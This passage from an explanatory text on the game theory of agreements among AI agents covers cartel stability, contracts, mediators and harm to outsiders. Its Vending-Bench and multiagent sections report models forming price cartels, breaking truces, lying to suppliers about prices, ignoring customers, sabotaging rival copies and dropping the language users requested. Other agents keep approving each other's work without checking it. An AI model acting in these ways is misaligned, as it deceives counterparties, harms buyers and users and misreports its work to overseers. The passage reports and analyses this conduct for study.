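The sellers can solve this with a penalty that benefits those who impose it. For one period, the offender sells nothing and the other two supply 4 units each. They earn 16 each, so they would refuse to end the penalty early and go back to earning 12. The offender could earn 4 by selling during its penalty, but that would restart the penalty, and it would lose the 12 it would otherwise earn in the next period. With this rule, the agreement holds if the discount factor is at least 1/3.

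A group can also break an agreement that no single party would break alone. Suppose any two of the agents D, E and F can earn 100 together. If all three share 100 equally in every period, an agent that leaves alone gets nothing, so the agreement passes the single-party test at any discount factor. But two agents that leave together can get 50 each instead of 33.3. The three sellers face less risk of a group breach. Two sellers that break their agreement together earn only 12.5 each while the third keeps to it, and 8 each if they continue to act as one after the third starts competing. If two parties exchange private messages and then both change course at once, that is a sign of a group breach.

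### Vending machines that compete

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has watched language models make and break price agreements in a simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and handles complaints. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat it. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. The prompt makes profits and the bank balance the agent's primary goal, and the year-end balance the only measure of success.

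In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They may trade and work together, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. According to Inc. Russia, the agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw human pseudonyms instead of model names. They could also report each other to the management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that every report got the same automated reply and nobody intervened.

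Besides Anthropic's Claude models, the table includes GPT models from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Kimi from Moonshot AI and Grok from xAI.

| Round in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
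| June, five games | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed them; Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July, six games | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in every game |
| September, four games | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Inc. lists the participants in the earliest of these rounds. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.6 also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it.

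In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model checked whether the rules forbade price coordination, decided that they did not, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened to start a price war if a rival undercut the agreed price, and told one rival that it had larger reserves. Andon Labs concluded that when the model declined to collude, it seemed to do so more from fear of punishment than from ethical objections. A model with that motive may start to collude once it learns that nobody is checking.

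In a run described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and unethical "even in a simulation" but later considered it under the name of market stabilisation. It proposed cartels but finished behind both of its rivals. In other business simulations covered by the report, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference may be partly because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, although a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

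The July round produced the clearest breach. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched that price. Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

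Opus 5 tried to enforce pricing agreements itself. It began selling goods wholesale, offered rivals discounts only if they kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It had also planned to undercut some of its own agreements on the most profitable products. Customers had less leverage over it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid them $8.54 in refunds over six games and in one run reasoned that there was no clear penalty for ignoring their emails. Sol won despite paying $655 in refunds.

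### The September round

The September models formed no cartels. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and ended with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

All three models still deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but claimed to be paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another already charged it $2.45 for a product,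 when it had only asked for that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A model that refuses to fix prices can still be an unreliable party to an ordinary supply agreement.

The July cartels do not seem to have made their members much richer. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Sol and Opus 5 ended with about 77% and 63% of their average balances when running a machine without rivals. The September models, which did not collude, ended with between 73% and 88% of theirs. The models differ, and the July balances are approximate, so the comparison is only suggestive. Opus 5's average without rivals was $11,182, which some press reports, including TechRepublic's, mistakenly give as its arena balance.

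### Why the $2.15 floor did not hold

Suppose customers always choose the cheapest machine and machines with equal prices split sales equally. The overnight collapse of Opus 5's water sales fits this assumption, and Andon Labs says arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option. For each bottle sold at the location, a seller that keeps to the floor earns a third of 65 cents, or 21.7 cents. A seller that undercuts by a cent earns 64 cents for one day. If its rivals then cut prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards, so the floor holds if the daily discount factor is at least (64 − 21.7)/64, or about 0.66.

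Only the final balance counts, so a dollar earned in December is worth about as much as one earned in January. If the other two kept to the floor throughout, undercutting them would pay only on the last two days. Yet Sol undercut them as soon as it had an agreement.

Its rivals' weak response may explain this. The calculation assumes that they cut their prices to cost, but Opus 5 only matched the price of $2.14. If all three sellers stay at $2.14, the offender loses a third of a cent per bottle sold at the location, and these losses take 127 days to cancel out the first day's gain. Even a breach on the first day of the year would cost it only about 1% of what it would have earned from the floor. If a seller expects its rivals to match its price or sign a new truce, it has little reason to keep its word. Opus 5 broke 11 truces in six games, so it must have broken at least two in one of them.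 That suggests its rivals forgave it, unless it broke truces with both at the same time.

Sellers may also break agreements because they know when the year ends. A seller that expects any price floor to collapse loses nothing by undercutting early. It can gain by proposing a floor it doesn't intend to keep, because it then takes the whole market for a day while its rivals charge more. Opus 5 planned to break its own agreements, so at least one of the models could act this way. In a simpler version of this explanation, sellers cooperate until the end is close. A cluster of breaches near the end of the year would support that version, but Sol's breach doesn't fit it.

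Rank might also have mattered more to the agents than money. TechRepublic describes their mission as making more money than the other models, but Andon Labs says the agents were scored individually, and its published prompt for a single machine mentions only the agent's own balance. If the agents saw the game as a contest, a one-day lead was worth having even if the price floor collapsed. Sol's request to have Opus 5 disqualified fits this motive, but removing a competitor would also have raised Sol's own profits.

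The models knew they were in a simulation, and an agent may break a promise there that it would keep in a real market. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told the press that this is no reason to dismiss the results, because nobody has shown that current models can tell a game from real life as people usually can.

Weak retaliation requires the fewest assumptions of these explanations because it is based on a rival's known response. However, it still relies on one well-described incident, and several of the explanations could be true at once.

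### How much a few games can show

The totals for broken truces do not show how reliable each model is, because they leave out the truces that held. A model that breaks 11 of 40 truces keeps 72.5% of them, while a model that breaks its only truce keeps none. Truces within a game also influence each other, so the 14 breaches are not independent and should be treated as evidence from six games.

Some differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance. If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were equally likely to join cartels, a split of six games out of six against none out of four would occur about 0.5% of the time. But the two models faced different rivals, which may have affected what each tried. Four games without a cartel are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that colludes in up to 53% of games. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is less certain, since a difference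 at least as large as 9 out of 12 against 4 out of 12 would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

Larger samples are expensive. If a rule change cut the share of games with a breach from 80% to 40%, an experimenter would need about 23 games under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Andon Labs puts the cost of one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $476 for Opus 5.5. If a year in the arena costs about the same, 46 games between these two models would cost almost $27,000.

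### Copies that cooperate and copies that defect

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a different kind of failure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The agents could talk to each other and settled on the same strategy. They then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The paper gives no figures for this game, so the result shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

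Suppose all three sellers in the sellers' market are copies of one model, and each works out that it can earn 16 by supplying 4 units while the others supply 2 each. All three then supply 4 units, the price falls to the unit cost of 10, and each earns nothing instead of the 12 it would have earned under the agreement. The 4/7 test overstates the gain from a breach here because it assumes that only one seller breaks the agreement. An agent that realised its copies would do whatever it did would compare 12 with zero and keep the agreement.

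Similar agents can also agree easily. In a second game, Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete on price, with the same wholesale cost and an instruction to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When they had no direct way to communicate, they watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. The folk theorem allows for this, since it requires only that players can see what the others did and respond. The tendency to reason alike could explain both why copies easily settle on a common price and why they break a promise at the same moment.

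Agents that can communicate may still fight. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon began sabotaging each other's work, for example by locking accounts and running scripts that shut down rival processes. In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce within the four hours. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Agents based on the more capable Mythos models still often locked out the others before making peace.

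Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament to see which version ran best. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the language their users had asked for. The agreement held without outside enforcement, but each run lasted only a few hours, and no later dispute gave the losers a chance to go back on it.

Agreements can also outlast their purpose. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) finds that pairs of agents that review each other's work keep approving it without verifying it after the reward for doing so ends. The formula for the discount factor does not predict this, because it assumes that agents respond to every change in their payoffs.

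### Testing a particular agreement

An analyst can start with the formula (b − k)/(b − p), but p, the payoff after a breach, depends on how the other parties respond. To measure it, the analyst can replace one party with a program that keeps the agreement until a set day and then breaks it once. The test should record how long the others take to notice, what they do and when they return to the original terms. If they merely match the new price, as Opus 5 did, p is close to k, and the parties must be far more patient for the agreement to hold than a calculation based on a price war would suggest.

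Further runs can change one condition at a time. In one version, the game can end at random, so that no agent knows which period is the last. In another, the instructions can state that rivals' earnings do not matter. A third can give the agents lasting identities and a record of past breaches that carries over to later games. If an agent breaks fewer promises in one of these versions, its reliability depends on the condition that was changed, and the analyst should check whether that condition holds where the agreement will operate.

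When several parties run on the same model, the analyst should also have two or more of them break the agreement at once, and test the agreement again with different models in some of the roles. An agreement among copies may hold only because they reason alike, and it could fail as soon as one owner switches to another model.

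## Judge the devices that make promises binding

Agents that will meet only once, or that cannot see each other's breaches, cannot rely on repetition to sustain an agreement. They need a device that makes a breach unprofitable or impossible. They can sign a contract, let each other read their code, or hand their decisions to a third program.

### Contracts

The prisoner's dilemma shows what a contract has to achieve. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares several such devices, uses a version in which two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

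A formal contract attaches payments to later actions. Suppose both agents sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| An agent's own payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | 1.5 | 1 |

With the contract, cooperating is better by 0.5 in both columns. Any penalty above 1 makes cooperation the best choice, and at exactly 1 the agents are indifferent. In general, the penalty has to exceed the most a party can gain from a breach.

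This calculation assumes that the enforcer recognises every breach. If it catches a breach with probability d and wrongly penalises a cooperating party with probability f, the penalty has to exceed 1/(d − f). If d is 50% and f is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 instead of 1. The enforcer also has to be able to collect the penalty, which is difficult if an owner can delete an agent that owes money and start another. A marketplace can solve this by taking a deposit from each principal.

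Contracts can also add payments that make a deal worthwhile for both parties when no choice of actions alone would. Suppose agent A can either do a job that is worth 10 to agent B and nothing to A, or do something else that earns A 1. If B signs a contract to pay A 5 for the job, each ends up with 5. This works only if the payment is worth about as much to A as it costs B.

Both parties have to accept the terms. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed that promises of payment do not lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each party makes them on its own. A contract that both can sign makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both to reject the contract and defect.

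Early learning experiments left the agents little to negotiate. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt et al. (2024) fixed the form of the contract in advance, so the agents bargained only over a number in it. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some contracts of this kind rule out every equilibrium in which the agents' total payoff is below the maximum, but they can divide the gains very unequally.

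### Contracts that agents write themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate their own terms. Two agents cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, so they often need each other's chips. An agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left.

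Without a contract, an agent can promise to pay for some of the other's steps, but nothing makes it keep that promise. On average, the agents failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

Wyse and colleagues tested contracts in code and in ordinary language. A code contract lists the squares that each agent will pay for, and a program transfers the chip when the other agent reaches one of them. An agent that cannot pay scores zero. With an ordinary-language contract, a judge model rereads the whole negotiation on every turn and decides whether the contract covers the move.

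Code contracts raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a code contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract.

The agents agreed to cover about 2.6 squares per game under both kinds of contract, although they needed 4 on these boards. But agents with an ordinary-language contract proposed fewer than half as many further deals, and when they refused a deal, they usually argued that their contract made it unnecessary. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if the parties treat it as complete.

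When only one agent needed help, code contracts raised its score by 68% and did not significantly change the other agent's score. The agent that needed no help had little reason to sign, and a better negotiator would probably have demanded something in return. The experiment is also limited because each model played only against a copy of itself, five of the six models played each board once under each set of rules, and none of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026.

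### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents have an option that people lack, which is to show each other exactly how they will decide. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each principal submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the simplest program that leads to cooperation:

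1. If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

If both principals submit this program, they get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the one that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program, and they need no court, deposit or second meeting.

This program's weakness is that it requires an exact match. If one owner renames a variable or installs an update, the two programs defect against each other, even though each would still cooperate with a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds whose AI managers need different code because the funds support different causes.

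Some sturdier programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Another, proposed by Oesterheld in 2019, cooperates with a probability of 1% and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two copies of this second program meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average, and every level above copies that cooperation. A program that always defects against it gets a payoff of 3 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, averaging 1.02, less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

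These results assume that the code an agent shows is the code that runs, and that the other side can work out what it does. Both conditions are hard to meet for an agent built on a language model, because its choices depend on billions of learned parameters and on its prompt. It is more practical to put a short program between the model and the market, so that the model proposes actions and the program blocks any that would break the agreement. The other party then needs to check only the program and whether the model can bypass it.

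Readable code can also hurt its owner. It may reveal the highest price a buyer's agent will pay, and it can encourage commitment races.

Agents can use verified changes to their code to disarm in stages. One agent removes a harmful option, the other checks the change and removes one of its own, and they repeat this. Each step has to be small enough that neither agent gains by stopping partway. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that a suitable sequence does not always exist.

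### Replacing a fight with a cheaper contest

Agents that can commit perfectly may still commit to incompatible demands. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. It changes the game so that every party does at least as well as it would have in the original game, no matter how they would have played it.

Suppose two principals send delegates to claim a warehouse worth 100. If both delegates yield, they share it, and if only one claims it, that one gets everything. If both claim it, they fight a legal battle that costs each side 70. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each gets −20 on average.

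The principals could replace the battle with a simulation that picks the same winner and costs each side 10. The winner would end up with 90 instead of 30, and the loser with −10 instead of −70.

| A principal's average payoff | Other yields | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 50 | 0 |
| Claim, with the battle | 100 | −20 |
| Claim, with the simulation | 100 | 40 |

However, the smaller loss from a contest makes claiming each delegate's best choice, whatever the other does. Both would then claim and get 40 each, which is worse if they would otherwise have shared and got 50 each.

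To prevent this, the principals also tell their delegates to choose as if the simulation cost 70. The delegates then claim as often as before, and the only change is that a clash gives each side 40 instead of −20. In one equilibrium of the original game, each delegate claims with probability 5/7, so they clash 51% of the time. The change raises each principal's average payoff from 14.3 to 44.9.

Each principal is tempted to cheat. If one secretly told its delegate the true cost, that delegate would always claim and would average 57.1. The arrangement therefore works only if each side can verify the other's instructions.

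This approach is attractive because nobody has to predict how the delegates will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) contrasts it with choosing between a game of Chicken and $5 for each player, where the better choice depends on how the players would play Chicken.

It does require delegates to treat equivalent games alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes this for games that have the same structure and contain no action that is always worse than another. Language models may not satisfy the assumption. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the same games as stories and as bare payoff tables. In games where both players want to match but prefer different options, the models reached the highest combined payoff 23 percentage points less often with the bare tables. A delegate might likewise treat a simulation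 differently from a legal battle, whatever payoff its instructions assign to the simulation.

There can also be many safe improvements, and two principals that adopt different ones may still end up fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) addresses this with programs that can renegotiate. Each program first bargains as it otherwise would. If the result is wasteful, each lists better outcomes it would accept, and the two programs move to an efficient choice among the outcomes on both lists.

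DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each side has an incentive to take part under fairly mild assumptions about its beliefs. Adding a suitable fallback to its list does not lower a party's payoff when the talks succeed, and it helps when they would have failed. If both do this, each gets at least its payoff from the efficient agreement it likes least. In the warehouse example, that agreement gives the other side everything, so each is guaranteed 0, which is better than −20 but well short of 40. A party may still hold out for more if it expects the other to give way.

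According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this work, the parties must also commit independently, verify each other's commitments and know each other's payoffs. Each must also believe that making failure less harmful will not lead the other to bargain harder. This last condition seems the most doubtful, since an agent that can read the fallback in its counterpart's code knows it would lose less if bargaining failed.

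### Handing the choice to a mediator

In game theory, a mediator is a program that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for that agent if only one does. If both delegate, they get 2 each. An agent that stays out while the other delegates gets at most 1. If the other agent stays out, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting, so an agent never loses by delegating.

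With a mediator, the agents' own code doesn't have to match or even be readable, and the agents make no payments. But everyone has to trust the mediator to follow its rule. The mediator also chooses only among existing actions, so it could not help in the example where A needs a payment to do a job for B.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, use the term more broadly and argue that a mediator should influence which agents people deploy. In one example, two firms each choose between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Both firms choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If both chose the expensive model and the second did not add the tool, the first would get 3.91 and the second 4.23.

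If a platform bans the tool, the firms still choose cheap models but get payoffs of 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm loses slightly, so it would have reason to oppose the ban. An analyst should therefore check each party's payoff as well as the total.

A mediator can also change behaviour by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two firms' agents need a common message format. If both use free text, the firms gain 5 and 3. If both use a structured format, they gain 3 and 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A platform acting as mediator promises 8 to any firm that uses free text while the other does not. Free text is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so both use it and neither collects the 8. This works only if the firms believe that the platform would pay.

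Alternatively, the platform could toss a coin and recommend the same format to both firms. Each firm would average 4, and neither could gain by ignoring the recommendation. Advice is enough here because they both want to match. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent advised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting.

### Tests with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested these devices on six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, every model proposed a design, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design. The table gives the average gain as a share of the gain from full cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

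| Device | Average gain | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 23% to 32% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these devices can sustain full cooperation, provided that, for reputation, the record goes back far enough. The differences in results therefore come from how well the models used them. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because the weaker models did not reliably delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

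The gains were also uneven across models, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the gain from full cooperation, while GPT-4o earned 45%. A model can exceed 100% only if others get less than their share. A contract binds both sides to its terms, including any that a weak negotiator should have refused.

Cobben and colleagues found a different ranking. They turned risks from a public database into 1,535 stories, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Without a device, six models, each playing against itself, reached the highest total payoff in 62% of games. A mediator raised this share by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it by only 3. These figures replace an earlier range of 14 to 18 points. They show how often the models reached the highest total, not by how much the total rose.

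The devices in this study were only sentences added to the prompt. The "mediator" was an adviser that recommended the cooperative action but could not act for anyone, so a purely self-interested agent in a prisoner's dilemma would have ignored it. The improvement suggests that models tend to follow expert advice, a tendency that might not last if developers train them to pursue their principals' interests more strictly.

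Each model read in the "contract" that the other side had bound itself, but the contract did not bind the model reading it. In Chicken, models that read that the other driver would swerve often drove straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% of games. A contract should therefore bind both parties at once and make clear to each that the other knows they are both bound.

Tewolde and colleagues provide the better evidence about agents that pursue their own payoff, because their contracts and mediators changed what each choice earned. But their games were short and their rules were always enforced, so the study does not show how these devices would work if enforcement were unreliable.

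### Harmful agreements become binding too

All of these devices strengthen an agreement by changing what the parties gain from keeping it, regardless of how it affects outsiders. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game, an agent gains 1 by lowering its quality, so a penalty just above 1 protects the high quality that the public receives. In the sellers' market, a seller gains 4 by breaking the cartel agreement, so a penalty just above 4 protects the cartel and could do so even if the market opened only once.

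A mediator could do the same. Suppose all three sellers use a pricing program that sells 2 units for each of them if all delegate, and 3 units for each of the other two if one leaves. A seller that leaves can earn at most 9, compared with 12 if it stays, so all three have reason to stay.

Even a safe Pareto improvement can harm outsiders, because it is safe only for the parties. If the three sellers fight a price war that lowers the price to their cost of 10, the buyers' surplus rises to 72. If the sellers instead settle their dispute with a simulation and keep the price at 16, the buyers' surplus is 18. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise caution in applying their research, since agents could use the same devices to collude.

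One reply is that contracts are easier to control than informal understandings. An enforcer has to know what the parties agreed, and Wyse and colleagues describe a contract as a representation of the agreement that everyone involved can observe. A cartel that relies on a marketplace to collect its penalties has to show the marketplace its terms, and the marketplace can refuse to enforce them. A record of the terms can also help an investigator, who might find no evidence if the sellers had only matched each other's prices.

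This is a good reason to prefer contracts that pass through an accountable enforcer, but it has limits. A contract in code can transfer money automatically, without review. A pair of matching programs needs no enforcer, so there is no one who could refuse to enforce the agreement. The terms may also look harmless, because a promise to supply exactly 2 units does not mention what buyers will pay. In Wyse and colleagues' experiments, the judge model decided only what the agents had agreed to, not whether the agreement deserved enforcement.

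Refusing to enforce a deal also does not remove the parties' other reasons to keep it. Sellers that meet every day and can see each other's prices may be patient enough to sustain a cartel without a contract. Refusal is therefore most effective against harmful deals that the parties could not sustain alone, such as an agreement to rig a single auction or a pact whose breaches are hard to detect.

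## Work out what outsiders gain or lose

A marketplace has to recognise harmful deals before it can refuse to enforce them. The characteristic function does not help, because it assigns each coalition a single number and omits the coalition's effect on everyone outside it.

### One number per coalition is not enough

No single number describes what one of the three sellers can earn alone, because its earnings depend on what the other two do. It earns 9 if they compete separately, 16 if they act as one, and nothing if they flood the market.

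Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed the characteristic function for zero-sum games, where a coalition should expect outsiders to hurt it as much as they can, because its losses are their gains. Ray (2007) argues in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* that theorists should drop the characteristic function where groups affect one another in other ways.

Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, proposed a more general starting point. A partition puts each player in exactly one group. The partition function gives a coalition's payoff as v(S, π), where S is the coalition and π is the partition, so the payoff can depend on how everyone else is grouped. Three sellers have five partitions: all separate, all together, and three that pair two sellers and leave one out. Ten agents have 115,975, so analysts usually look for a formula for the payoffs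 instead of listing every partition.

Suppose two of the three sellers in the sellers' market join and choose their combined quantity together, while the third stays out. Each side does best by subtracting the other side's quantity from 12 and supplying half the result, so both supply 4 units. The price is 14, and each side earns 16. In general, if the sellers form m separate groups, each group earns 144/(m + 1)², whatever its size.

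| | All separate | Two act as one | All act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total quantity | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Price | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Profit of each seller in the agreement | – | 8 | 12 |
| Profit of each seller outside it | 9 | 16 | – |
| Buyers' surplus | 40.5 | 32 | 18 |
| Total for sellers and buyers | 67.5 | 64 | 54 |

### Why a partial agreement can hurt its members

The two sellers that join earn 8 each, down from 9. They cut their combined supply from 6 units to 4 to raise the price, but they end up worse off because the third seller responds by supplying 4 units instead of 3. If it had stayed at 3, the pair would have supplied 4.5 units and earned 20.25 together, more than their combined 18 before joining.

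Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that some mergers reduce the joint profits of the firms that merge, a result economists call the merger paradox. A group can need to be large before its members gain by joining. With ten sellers in the example market, each earns 1.19 when all compete. Sellers that act as one earn only 1.13 each if there are eight of them, but 1.78 each if there are nine.

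This result depends on whether sellers choose quantities or prices. When they choose quantities, outsiders produce more as the group produces less. Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed in 1985 that when sellers of differing products choose prices instead, outsiders tend to respond to a merger by raising their own prices, and even a small group gains. An analyst who finds that a partial agreement would hurt its members should check whether the outsiders compete on quantity or price before dismissing the risk that the agreement will form.

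### What a leaver expects of the others

When all three sellers act as one, each earns 12. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the seller that left earns 16. If the other two also split, each of the three earns 9. Whether the agreement is stable depends on which of these outcomes a seller expects if it leaves.

The core cannot settle this because it is calculated from a single figure for what a lone seller can earn. If that figure is 16, the three sellers need 48 between them but have only 36, so the core is empty. If it is 9, the equal division is in the core. If it is zero, even a division that gives one seller almost nothing can be in the core. Whether the market looks stable therefore depends on an assumption that the characteristic function does not make explicit.

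Ray resolves this by working out what the two remaining sellers would do. They earn 8 each if they stay together and 9 each if they split, so they split. A seller that foresees this expects 9 from leaving and prefers to stay. The full agreement is stable as long as it gives every seller at least 9.

This prediction requires an agent to think two steps ahead. A short-sighted agent might expect the others to carry on as before and leave in the hope of earning 16. All three would then end up with 9. The prediction also fails if the remaining sellers stay together out of habit. Cahyono's pairs of agents kept approving each other's work after the reward for it had ended, and if two sellers behaved like this, leaving would be profitable. An analyst can test for this by withdrawing one agent from the agreement and recording whether the others stay together.

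Whether the full agreement holds also depends on the number of sellers. Ray, drawing on joint work with the economist Rajiv Vohra, finds that in markets like this one it holds with up to four. With six sellers, a full agreement would earn each of them 6. If one leaves, the other five earn 3.2 each by staying together and 2.9 each by splitting, so they stay together and the leaver earns 16. None of the five wants to follow, because the next departure would cause the rest to split. The predicted result is a cartel of five with one seller outside. Buyers then pay 14, compared with 16 under a full cartel and 11.7 if all six sellers competed.

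Ray's calculation assumes that leaving is final, as it may be for a firm that builds a factory. A software agent can often rejoin within minutes. The agents left behind could then offer the leaver better terms to return, or split up to make staying outside less attractive. The analyst needs to know how hard it is to reverse a departure, because this can determine whether the same payoffs support a full agreement or only a partial one.

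### Counting everyone

Set against the buyers' loss of 22.5, the sellers' gain of 9 from the full agreement leaves a net loss of 13.5.

The buyers still buy 6 units and pay 3 more for each, so 18 of their loss is a transfer to the sellers. The other 4.5 is what they would have gained from the 3 units they no longer buy. The sellers also give up 9 in profit on those units. The net loss is therefore 13.5, the amount by which buyers valued those 3 units above what they cost to make. This counts as a loss even to someone who does not care whether sellers or buyers hold the money.

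The general test compares two situations, one with the agreement and one without it:

1. List everyone whose payoff the agreement changes, including any principal that did not approve it.
2. Estimate what each would get without the agreement.
3. Estimate what each gets with it, after outsiders have responded and perhaps formed groups of their own.
4. Add up the changes for the parties and for the outsiders, and then add the two totals.

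The usual error is to count only the parties' surplus, and the field's terminology makes this easy to do. Ray calls the full cartel efficient and explains in a footnote that he means efficient for the firms, not for consumers, who are not among the agents he studies. Leaving consumers out is reasonable in a theory of which coalitions form. But a reader who sees only that some agents "reached an efficient agreement" could mistake a loss of 13.5 for a gain of 9. Negotiation experiments that report the share of possible gains captured have the same limit if they count only the negotiators' gains.

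Listing outsiders separately also helps, because one agreement can affect them in opposite ways. When two of the three sellers join, the third gains 7 and the buyers lose 8.5. A single figure of −1.5 for "outsiders" would hide both effects. The pair itself loses 2, so the total for everyone falls by 3.5.

When outsiders' losses are hard to measure, as they often are, the analyst can work out how large those losses would have to be to cancel the parties' gain. For the full cartel, that is 9 in total, or 1 for each of the 9 units that buyers would have bought under competition. Since the price rises by 3, it is clear even without a precise estimate of demand that buyers lose more than 9.

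An agreement can raise the total and still leave outsiders worse off. If the parties gained 20 and outsiders lost 5, the total would rise by 15, but the agreement would be a Pareto improvement among everyone affected only if the outsiders actually received at least 5 in compensation.

### Swapping goods that can be copied

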